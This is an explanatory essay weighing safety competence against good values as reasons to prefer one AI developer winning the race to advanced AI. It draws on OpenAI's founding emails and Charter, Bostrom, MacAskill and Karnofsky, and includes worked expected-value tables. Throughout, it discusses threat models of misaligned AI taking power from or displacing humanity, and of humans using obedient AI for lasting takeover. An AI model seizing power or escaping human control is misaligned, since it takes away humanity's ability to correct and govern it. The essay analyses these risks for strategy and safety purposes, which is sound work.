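# Safety Competence or Good Values: Two Reasons to Prefer One AI Developer Winning

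## Why would anyone want one AI developer to win?

An AI developer is an organisation that builds the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Most are companies, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but a government could also run its own project. OpenAI and some of its rivals are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

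Many people who follow this competition hope that a particular developer will win it. Winning here means reaching AI far more capable than rivals' AI, early enough to gain decisive influence over what follows. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in his Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* that AI able to automate scientific research would set off an explosion in productivity and then in new technologies. He thinks the governments, companies and people ahead at that moment could have an outsized say in what happened next. Nobody knows whether any developer will get so far ahead, but the preference still makes some sense if a lead merely gives its holder more influence than rivals have.

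However, a lead is of little use to a developer unless its AI does what the developer wants. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend rather than goals of its own. Karnofsky ranks failure here as the worst way for the transition to go, because AI systems with their own objectives could sideline humanity, or drive it extinct if humans got in the way. Alignment does not require the developers' intentions to be good, so a well-aligned system will carry out bad ones very effectively.

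People therefore give two different reasons for preferring one winner. The first is safety competence, meaning skill at alignment research and at managing the risks of building and running AI. A more competent winner is less likely to lose control of what it has built. The second is good values, meaning that the winner intends to use the power it would get from advanced AI better than its rivals would, for instance by sharing that power widely instead of keeping it. Someone can hold either reason without the other, for example by thinking that a company has the most careful engineers in the industry but a chief executive whom nobody should trust with that much power. How much each reason counts depends on whether success means only that humanity survives and keeps its place, or also that the future is a good one.

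### Willingness to pay for safety

A developer's willingness to give up speed, money or position to reduce risk fits neither reason neatly. It is a matter of values, because it depends on what the people in charge care about, but like safety competence, it affects survival. Willingness and competence each lose most of their value without the other. A developer may know exactly how to test a model for hidden goals but skip the tests to meet a launch date. Another may delay a launch by six months but learn nothing useful because its researchers do not know what to look for.

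A company's willingness to use safety measures is easily mistaken for competence at safety, as an example from the blogger Scott Alexander shows. Writing on Astral Codex Ten when OpenAI was best known for the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, he asked whether people worried about AI should prefer that OpenAI reach superintelligence in 2040 or that Facebook reach it in 2044. He leaned towards OpenAI because it would probably be willing to try whatever "half-baked alignment measures" researchers had found by then, even if they took extra time and money, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". This argument depends on OpenAI being more willing to use safety measures than Facebook. It doesn't require OpenAI's researchers to be more skilled, since either company could use measures developed elsewhere.

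Alexander admits that he made the dates up, and that the answer could change if they were 2030 and 2060, since thirty more years of research might produce alignment methods so good that even sceptics would use them. He then adds a third option, in which China gets there in 2048, and mentions the boost that AI would give to China's surveillance state. That is a worry about what the winner would do with AI that works, so the reason for preferring one option to another changes partway down the list.

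### What the founders said they wanted

Both reasons appear in the founding of OpenAI, the second more prominently. A lawsuit between two of the founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, made much of their early correspondence public, and the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collect it. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If so, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. Altman gave no reason in that email for ruling Google out.

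Altman came closer to one a month later. The new project would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest", and he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". "Safest" covers two different risks here. Spreading AI among many people guards against one group ruling everyone else, but it does nothing to stop the AI from pursuing goals that nobody intended. Although he wanted to distribute the technology, Altman also proposed that a foundation own it and use it "for the good of the world", with five people (himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz) deciding what that meant whenever it was not obvious.

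Musk stated his motive more plainly. In February 2016 he told colleagues that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April, in a comment meant for a journalist, he wrote that they had created OpenAI because power over AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person. Safety comes up mostly as a matter of procedure. In November 2015, for example, Altman suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Neither man claimed in these emails that OpenAI's researchers would know better than DeepMind's how to make AI safe.

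By 2017 the founders had begun to fear the same thing of one another. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline, Musk and the other founders agreed that summer that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to raise billions of dollars for computing power, and Musk then demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In September two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed him to object. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their objection that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good* uses that phrase as the heading for its account of the email.

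OpenAI published its timeline while Musk was suing, and Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, so these documents are weak evidence about his intentions. They are better evidence of what Sutskever and Brockman feared, because the two wrote the email at the time and sent it to Musk himself. This danger is usually called human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. It doesn't require a failure of alignment, since an AI that followed its owner's instructions perfectly would be the ideal tool for it.

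Anthropic began with the other concern. In Alexander's account, some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found what they billed as "an even-more-safety-conscious alternative", and most of the $580 million the company had raised came from people convinced by this pitch. Its president promised a "culture and governance" that would let Anthropic keep developing AI responsibly as it grew. This is a claim about willingness at least as much as skill, since culture and governance determine whether a company acts on what its safety researchers tell it. Alexander repeats the pitch without testing it, and he reports that informed people already disagreed about whether Anthropic had drifted from it. He also traces DeepMind to safety motives, noting that co-founder Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and that co-founder Demis Hassabis has spoken of pausing to analyse such systems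 as they get close. On this history, the founders of all three leading developers said they cared about safety, and two of the companies began because their founders did not want to leave the job to an existing one.

### The control problem and the political problem

The founders' emails mix the two concerns. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, clearly separated them in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which describes two problems that very advanced AI creates. The control problem is "how to design AI systems such that they do what their designers intend". The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that such AI empowers to use it "in ways that promote the common good". A winner needs safety competence to solve the control problem. If the winner is also going to settle the political problem more or less alone, everyone else needs it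 to have good values.

Bostrom considered whether AI developers should publish their code and research, a case where the two problems call for opposite policies. Openness may help politically by making it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of AI. But publishing code and scientific results can also bring competitors closer together. In a close enough race, he argued, a developer may be unable to win while using any safety method that causes delay or limits performance. A developer with a long lead can use some of that time to be cautious, but one that is only a month ahead may lose if it slows down, even if it is just as willing to do so.

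People at OpenAI had already had this argument in private. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is concealed in the published emails, warned Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. Sutskever conceded that if AI improved very suddenly, and if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to success, and that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should share in the benefits. Two months later Brockman was more optimistic, suggesting that many agents of roughly equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check. His argument answers the political problem, but it helps with the control problem only if most of the agents are themselves under control.

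Bostrom favoured two narrower kinds of openness, about safety measures and about a developer's goals. If a developer publishes its safety methods, rivals can adopt them, which narrows the gap in competence and weakens that reason for caring who wins. Publishing its goals lets outsiders inspect them, but does not by itself lead rivals to share them.

### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI combined the two concerns in its Charter. It feared a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

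The fear behind this promise is only about safety, and any careful rival would address that. But the promise also requires the rival to be "value-aligned", which leaves OpenAI free to keep competing against a careful rival with the wrong aims. This requirement fits the rest of the OpenAI Charter, which commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

OpenAI's Charter defines neither "value-aligned" nor "safety-conscious." "Value-aligned" could mean sharing OpenAI's mission or serving humanity's interests more generally. "Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, which is closer to willingness to make sacrifices for safety than to competence. A project could worry about every danger, be bad at preventing them, and still qualify. The Charter also names no outside judge, so OpenAI would presumably assess its own competitor, despite having strong commercial reasons to find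 it lacking. Even so, the promise to stop competing was unusual, because a developer can give up few things for safety that are worth more than its place in the race.

Critics used the clause against OpenAI's management in 2025, when the company planned to free its business from the control of its nonprofit parent. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that included law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to oppose the plan. OpenAI had argued that its structure put it at a disadvantage in attracting investors and staff. The signatories replied that attracting more of them helps OpenAI's mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors, which they doubted. They cited reports of hurried safety testing and of a broken promise to give a fifth of the company's computing resources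 to a safety team. These complaints are about OpenAI's willingness to act safely, and the signatories did not say that it lacked skilled people. To address the fear that a Chinese company might build AGI first, OpenAI could assist another American developer, much as the Charter envisages.

The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 on altered terms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a declared public purpose), and OpenAI's *Our structure* gives both the same mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, requires the new corporation to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles that the corporation "will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist,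 but had a large reservation because OpenAI had not put the commitment into the corporation's certificate of incorporation, which would have made it legally binding. The memorandum's wording supports this reservation, since the company's only definite duty regarding the Charter is to publish it.

Six months later, OpenAI's newest statement of its principles omitted the promise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The closest he came to the old promise was saying that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI could do that without ceasing to compete, and Altman did not specify what would trigger the collaboration or what criteria a partner would have to meet. Euronews (2026)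 compared the two documents and concluded in a headline that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

OpenAI's pages do not establish that much. In June 2026 the Charter, including the clause, was still on the company's website, introduced as the principles that OpenAI uses to carry out its mission. OpenAI's *About* page still said that the company would consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". Altman did not mention the Charter in his principles, let alone repeal it. But OpenAI (2026), a policy agenda from the same month, named the five new principles as the ones that guide the company's work. The fairest reading is that the promise is still formally in place but the company's leaders have stopped appealing to it. Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change, but he did not explain this omission.

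The concern about concentrated power remains in the new principles. Altman strongly prefers a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a few companies control superintelligence. Later in 2026, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, supporting a competitive field over a race with one company as "sole winner". It also reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and asked for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind. OpenAI was claiming that it gave up some competitive advantage for safety, while admitting that this is hard to do when rivals may not do the same. A developer could sincerely take these positions while leading its rivals.

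### Caution and competition

Karnofsky describes a "caution" frame and a "competition" frame. In the caution frame, the worst outcomes come from developing powerful AI too fast or too recklessly, so the priority is coordination and time. In the competition frame, what matters most is who develops it first. The two often recommend contradictory actions, since people in the competition frame tend to want faster progress, while people in the caution frame see haste as one of the main things to avoid. But Karnofsky notes that someone who cares mainly about caution might want haste now, so that one country builds a lead and has room to slow down later.

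Safety competence and good values are both reasons that belong to the competition frame. A person who hopes that the most safety-competent developer wins is already thinking about who should be first, even if the hope comes from fear of misaligned AI. In Karnofsky's view, which frame people use depends largely on how hard they expect alignment to be. People who expect it to be very hard tend to favour caution, while those who expect it to be easy think that whoever develops advanced AI first will be able to use it effectively, so they focus on who that will be. There was no consensus on the difficulty when he wrote. An informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk produced estimates from under 5% to over 95% for the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future.

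Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but worries that people will overrate the competition frame. Helping the good side beat the bad side is more exciting than helping everyone avoid an impersonal disaster, and speeding up a favourite company can be lucrative. He also expects people to be overconfident about which countries and organisations are the good ones. Preferring one developer could still be right, but these concerns are a reason to ask anyone with such a preference exactly what that developer is supposed to be better at.

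His questions about who should lead mix values with competence. He asks whether the leading governments will be authoritarian and which are least likely to use AI to entrench the dominance of one group, both questions about values. In the same list, he asks about competence, namely which governments are likely to have a reasonable understanding of the risks when they make key decisions. For companies and individuals, he asks only which are most likely to "push things in a positive direction". A company could do that by solving alignment, by refusing to seize power once it had solved it, or by delaying a launch that its rivals would have rushed.

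## Which reason counts under each standard of success?

Suppose the imagined company with careful engineers and an untrustworthy chief executive reaches advanced AI first. Its AI is aligned and nobody dies, but the chief executive uses it for a human takeover, and no one can ever remove him or the successors he picks. Two people who agree on this can still disagree about whether the transition to advanced AI succeeded, because they want different things from it.

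### Three standards of success

Under the survival-only standard, an outcome fails only if AI kills humanity or permanently displaces it, whatever the future is otherwise like. Displacement includes cases in which people stay alive but AI runs the world for good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a misaligned AI that takes power from humanity but conserves the species, as humans have done with giant pandas. The chief executive's rule succeeds by this standard, since a human being is still in charge.

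An intermediate standard, the existential standard, also counts permanent tyranny as failure. It rests on the idea of an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in the online essay *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Ord divides these catastrophes into three kinds: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He also sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. A dystopia that only some of them want is "enforced", according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The chief executive's rule would be an enforced dystopia if it were bad enough.

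Bostrom's definition is similar. It covers the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". For people who want to do the most good for everyone, he proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. On this view, a developer's values matter only as far as they affect whether such a catastrophe happens.

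Philosophers have not settled where failure begins. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves considers whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. The choice could affect whether a dictatorship that might reform, but almost certainly will not, counts as a failure. Its people still have the potential for a good future but have lost most of their chance of getting one.

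The value-laden standard asks how good the surviving future is, so success comes in degrees. By this standard, a developer that would bring about a free but mediocre world does worse than one that would create a wonderful world, although both avoid catastrophe. This standard and the existential one would agree in practice if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* includes several arguments against that assumption. For example, a permanent dictator's society could fall anywhere between the worst and the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. Groups with different values could also divide up the resources of space, with some using them well and others badly.

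A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the article on the EA Forum, thought the gap between these two standards might still be small. Perhaps most of the things that could become locked in, meaning practically irreversible, would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. If the commenter is right, a person who worries about a winner's values loses little by using the existential standard, since most of the lasting damage that bad values could do would count as failure. The commenter granted that there are exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between good and bad civilisations.

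Another commenter thought a standard would be easier to agree on if it did not commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or ways of making decisions to lock in. Similarly, people comparing developers may roughly agree on who is more likely to keep humanity alive but rank the futures in which it survives in opposite orders.

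### Survival times value

Anyone using the value-laden standard has to weigh a better chance of survival against a better future. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) does this by multiplying two numbers he calls Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss.

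Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, derives this formula. They measure value by the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. The extinction of all life from Earth has a value of 0, and the best feasible future has a value of 1. By "best feasible" they mean a future at the 99.99th percentile, so good that a person would give only a one in ten thousand chance to anything better. The expected value of the future is then:

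(chance of survival × value given survival) + (chance of failure × value given failure)

If failure has a value of 0, the second half disappears and only the product of Surviving and Flourishing remains. A further assumption is that nothing done now changes humanity's chance of surviving later centuries. That chance then multiplies the value of every option by the same number without changing their ranking, so it can be left out.

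A world that misaligned AI has taken over would probably contain something of value. If only futures worth exactly 0 counted as failures, most work against AI takeover would therefore count as improving Flourishing, which is not what people usually mean. MacAskill and Trammell instead count a future as failed if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of 0. Some human coups then count as failures and others as survivals with low Flourishing. They admit that this division can be unintuitive, but could not think of a better one. It makes their "Surviving" closer to the existential standard than to the survival-only one. But their threshold is so low that a permanent tyranny worth 1% of the best feasible future would count as survival, while Ord might well call it an unrecoverable dystopia.

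To illustrate the formula, MacAskill supposes that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the future's expected value is 8% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of failure would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing only from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing the risk entirely.

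MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, but the multiple changes greatly with the inputs. If Surviving is 65% and Flourishing is 50%, the problem of futures that fall short is only 1.9 times as large as the problem of failing to survive. If they are 99% and 1%, it is 9,801 times as large. He also thinks improving Flourishing may be much harder than improving Surviving. He regards this as the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

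The multiple of 36 compares how much room for improvement each problem leaves. It does not show that a developer's values matter 36 times as much as its safety competence. The choice between developers depends on how much they differ from one another, and those differences may be small compared with the room for improvement. If every plausible winner would produce a future worth 10% of the best, the other 90% is irrelevant to who should win.

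### Comparing two developers

For each developer, let S be the chance that humanity survives if that developer wins, using the survival-only meaning of survival. Let V be the expected value of the future given that survival, as a fraction of the best feasible future. S therefore includes futures in which a human tyrant rules, and those futures pull V down. Safety competence and willingness to pay for safety both work mainly through S, and better intentions for the use of power work mainly through V, though how strongly they do so is a matter for evidence. If failure has a value of 0 whoever causes it, a developer's victory has an expected value of S × V. (Failures may be worth more or less than 0, which can change the comparison.)

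The difference between developers A and B then splits exactly into two parts:

S_A × V_A − S_B × V_B = (S_A − S_B) × average V + (V_A − V_B) × average S

Average V is halfway between V_A and V_B, and average S is halfway between S_A and S_B. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives S_A × V_B and S_B × V_A, each once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave the left-hand side. The first term is the contribution from the difference in survival, and the second is the contribution from the difference in the value of the future. Extra survival adds more when the surviving future is good, and a better future adds more when humanity is likely to see it.

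Under the survival-only standard, every surviving future counts the same, so V_A equals V_B, the second part is 0, and only S matters. Values can still affect the choice indirectly, because a developer's willingness to make sacrifices for safety raises S. But this standard gives no reason to prefer a developer merely because it would share power more widely after the danger had passed.

Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of survival if A wins and a 70% chance if B wins, but that the future, if humanity survives, would be better under B, worth 0.5 against 0.3 under A. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the lower half of the table, where alignment is much harder and both chances of survival are low.

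| Case | Developer | S | V | S × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival likely | A | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Survival likely | B | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Survival unlikely | A | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Survival unlikely | B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

When survival is likely, A is the better winner under the survival-only standard, by 0.90 to 0.70, and B is the better winner under the value-laden standard, by 0.35 to 0.27. Under the value-laden standard, A's advantage in survival adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, but its disadvantage in value subtracts 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which leaves it 0.08 behind. When survival is unlikely, A is the better winner under both standards. Its advantage in survival is now only 10 points and adds 0.04, but its disadvantage in value subtracts only 0.02, since humanity would probably not survive to experience the difference.

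The existential standard can favor either developer. Suppose humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving if A won and a 70% chance if B won, and that 30% of the surviving futures under A would be permanent tyrannies, against 5% under B. A would then avoid existential catastrophe 63% of the time (0.90 × 0.70) and B 66.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.95), so B would be slightly better. If only 20% of A's surviving futures were tyrannies, A would be better, at 72%. The developers' values affect this calculation only through the risk of tyranny.

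Using averages in the split avoids treating either developer as the baseline. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a similar split to compare an action with doing nothing. It defines "existential impact" as the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future under the baseline, and "trajectory impact" as the change in the future's value multiplied by the new probability. That works well when doing nothing is the natural baseline, but neither developer is a natural baseline for the other. In the case where survival is likely, A's advantage in survival would be worth 0.10 with B as the baseline and 0.06 with A as the baseline. The two parts add up to the same total either way, and using averages puts the survival part at the midpoint, 0.08.

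### Why the ratios decide

There is a quicker way to find the better winner under the value-laden standard. A is better when S_A × V_A is greater than S_B × V_B. Dividing both sides by S_B × V_A gives the rule:

A is better when S_A / S_B is greater than V_B / V_A

A should win if it improves the chance of survival by a larger factor than B improves the value of the surviving future. In both cases in the table, B's future is 1.67 times as good as A's. When survival is likely, the chance of survival under A is only 1.29 times the chance under B, so B should win. When survival is unlikely, it is 3 times the chance under B, so A should win.

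The comparison depends on ratios because the expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future if we survive. Raising the chance of survival from 5% to 15% triples the expected value, while raising it from 85% to 95% adds only about 12%, although both are gains of 10 points. Comparing developers A and B requires an estimate of how many times better B's future would be than A's, but not of how good the best feasible future is. If that future turned out to be a thousand times better than anyone had thought, the ranking would stay the same as long as A and B still achieved the same fractions of it.

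This person needs a view about what makes a future good, but need not believe in objective facts about value. MacAskill suggests that people who reject such facts can instead consider the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Two people with different preferences may therefore apply the same rule to the same developers and reach opposite conclusions.

No developer can offer more than a 100% chance of survival, which limits the ratio between A's chance and B's. If B's chance is 70%, A's can be at most 1.43 times as high. Since B's future is 1.67 times as good as A's in the example, B would be the better winner even if A were certain to keep humanity alive. If A's chance is 90%, A is the better winner only if B's is below 54%. People who think that every leading developer would probably keep its AI under control should therefore expect the choice to depend on values more often,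 provided that they care about more than survival.

Pessimists have more reason to care about competence, but not in every case. If A offers a 6% chance of survival and B offers 5%, A's chance is only 1.2 times as high, and B is still the better winner. A large proportional difference in the chance of survival favours competence. A low average chance makes such a difference possible but doesn't guarantee it.

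The ratio between the values of the two futures has no such limit. If A would almost certainly create a nearly worthless tyranny, B's future could be a hundred times as good, and no realistic advantage in A's competence would make up for that.

The rule also applies to choices about institutions. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments can set up a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of the future by 5%. The expected value is 99% of what a safe and freer future would be worth with a weaker government, and 95% with the strong one. Under Maxipok, the strong government is still the better choice, because extinction is an existential catastrophe and a 5% loss is not. The strong government improves the chance of survival by a factor of 1.01, while the weaker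 one makes the surviving future 1.05 times as good.

### When survival and value vary together

So far, A's competence has changed only its S. But a competent developer may make most of its difference in worlds that were already going badly, and the future in those worlds may be worse even if humanity survives. Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, Flourishing is 10% and the chance of survival is 80%, as before. But nearly all catastrophes happen in the badly run case, so if somebody prevents one, the probability that the world was badly run is 95%. The expected Flourishing of a rescued world is therefore only 1.9%, and the rescue is worth about a fifth of what the average suggests.

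Suppose that B faces these risks, and that A has the same values as B but is competent enough to halve both risks, to 1% and 19%. A's victory raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, an increase of an eighth. But it raises the expected value of the future only from 0.0962 to 0.0981, about 2%, because almost all of the extra surviving futures are badly run. A would get full credit for the 10 points under the survival-only standard and very little under the value-laden one. A's surviving futures would also be worth less on average than B's (about 0.109 against 0.120), even though the two developers have the same values. The ratio rule still gives the right answer if each V is the expected value given survival under that particular winner, but a lower V is not always evidence of worse intentions.

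The numbers in this example are invented, and the correlation could run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell suggest it may be possible to get far more capability out of a given amount of computing than anyone does today. Dangerous AI would then arrive more suddenly, making takeover more likely, and a good future would be more valuable because each computer could do more good. Preventing a takeover would therefore be worth more than an estimate based on the average. They find this less convincing than the argument about badly run worlds, but they call the question debatable. If the world is badly run because of the winner's own character, rather than for unrelated reasons, replacing the winner could improve both S and V.

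### How much a rival's safe victory is worth

Values can also enter a formal model through the payoffs that developers assign to one another's success. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). If a team wins, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Because each team chooses s, it represents how much a team is willing to sacrifice for safety more than how skilled the team is. The only skill in the model is skill at building AI, which helps a team win.

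Each team then assigns a number to how good it finds each result:

- its own AI succeeds: 1
- a rival's AI succeeds: 1 − e
- anyone's AI causes a disaster: 0

Armstrong and colleagues use e for enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, which matches the survival-only standard. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster. If e is above 1, the team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, a case the researchers mention but leave out of their model.

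If a team and its rival would both choose safety level s, the team expects s × 1 from its own victory and s × (1 − e) from its rival's. The team's gain from winning is the difference, s × e. Since safety is equal, this gain comes only from the team's preference about values. It shrinks as AI becomes less safe, because the team gains nothing from winning if its AI causes a disaster.

When the safety levels differ, the ratio rule applies again. In the earlier example, A's surviving future is worth 0.3 and B's is worth 0.5. A person who thinks B has the better values would set B's success at 1 and A's at 0.6, which makes e equal to 0.4. That person should still want A to win if A's chance of success is more than 1 / (1 − e) times B's, again 1.67. The more enmity a person feels, the larger the safety advantage a disliked developer needs, and at an e of 1 no advantage is large enough.

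However, enmity (e) measures only what a team wants, and a team may want to win for reasons unrelated to the good of humanity. A company that hopes to become rich and famous has a positive e even if its rival would use the AI just as well. Armstrong and colleagues also give every team the same enmity towards every other, so each prefers its own success to anyone else's. If A and B both prefer their own victory because each believes it has the better values, at most one of them is right. Anyone using e to compare developers therefore needs to estimate it from what each would do with the power, not from how strongly its leaders feel about losing.

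## When does the winner's safety competence change the chance of survival?

The earlier example assumed that humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving if A won and a 70% chance if B won. A's greater skill at safety could create such a gap only if three things are true. Alignment must be hard enough that a less skilled developer could fail, but not so hard that a skilled one would fail too. The winner must have both the time and the will to use its skill. And the skill must be hard to pass on, since otherwise rivals could learn it and humanity would benefit whoever won.

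### If nobody knows how to align AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have both worked on alignment for many years, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that solving it is far too hard for anyone now building AI. In the book's online supplement, they answer the question *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* with a flat no.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. People usually solve problems like this through trial and error, but they think humanity has no room for error with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Engineers would therefore have to understand the problem well enough to get it right the first time, and in their view engineers are nowhere near that. They write, "The AI’s preferences aren’t sneezed onto it by whoever’s standing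 closest." If they are right, nobody's good intentions or promises of care make any difference.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor. Scientists understood in theory how the reactor worked, and the operators had careful safety manuals, which they neglected. Nobody could write such a manual for AI today, because nobody understands the inner workings of these systems well enough to say what might go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give little credit for caution, since even a conscientious AI engineer has no reliable instructions to follow.

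The argument counts against both reasons for preferring a winner, since a developer that plans to share its power generously can't do so if its AI takes over. But the argument only works if partial knowledge barely helps, so that a developer who understands a fifth of the problem is hardly safer than one who understands none of it.

Karnofsky rejects that premise. In an online exchange about which company should win, he wrote that he did not see alignment as simply solved or unsolved. He thought several measures could improve the odds that early AI systems of roughly human ability would be aligned "enough", even if alignment science produced no pleasant surprises. If one lab pays more attention to alignment than another, and invests more in even basic measures, it could then matter which of them gets there first. (Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which benefits from this argument.)

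The two sides are partly discussing different systems, since Karnofsky's claim is about early AI at roughly the human level, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about superintelligence. Basic safety measures could be enough for the first and useless for the second. The main disagreement is over whether roughly aligned AI could help researchers align its more powerful successors before somebody builds superintelligence. If it could, a small early advantage in safety might last until superintelligence is built, but otherwise the more careful lab would only fail later.

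### If everyone succeeds

Alignment could also turn out to be easy. Perhaps the training methods that every developer already uses will make even very capable AI do what its developers intend. The chance of survival would then be close to 100% even if a careless developer won, so greater skill at alignment would add almost nothing.

In Karnofsky's account, expecting alignment to be easy tends to put people in the competition frame, where they care a great deal about who wins. But these people have the least reason to care about the winner's skill at alignment, so their preference has to rest mainly on values. The competence reason is strongest for someone who expects alignment to be hard but not hopeless.

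Even if alignment were easy, a developer's skill at managing other risks could matter. An AI that obeys its users perfectly could help one of them build a biological weapon, so a developer also needs safeguards against misuse. A winner that is competent at building them has some advantage, but only to the extent that misuse could kill or permanently displace humanity.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster. He concedes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but thinks the right choices can make them "very small".

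In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz calls it a belief in "operational excellence" with a moderate amount of caution, and says that Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. He grants that a developer can make the risks much worse by blundering, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he wrote that Anthropic is great if the problems are difficult but within the range of its approaches, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems are well beyond that range. The success of safeguards on today's systems does not settle which is true, because Yudkowsky and Soares fear AI far more capable than these systems.

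### Putting the difficulty into numbers

Someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is can divide their probability among the cases. The numbers below are illustrative, but they give the same 90% and 70% as before. "Hopeless" means that no developer could align its AI in the time available.

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Survival if A wins | Survival if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45% | 100% | 100% |
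| Within reach of skill | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Hopeless | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 90% | 70% |

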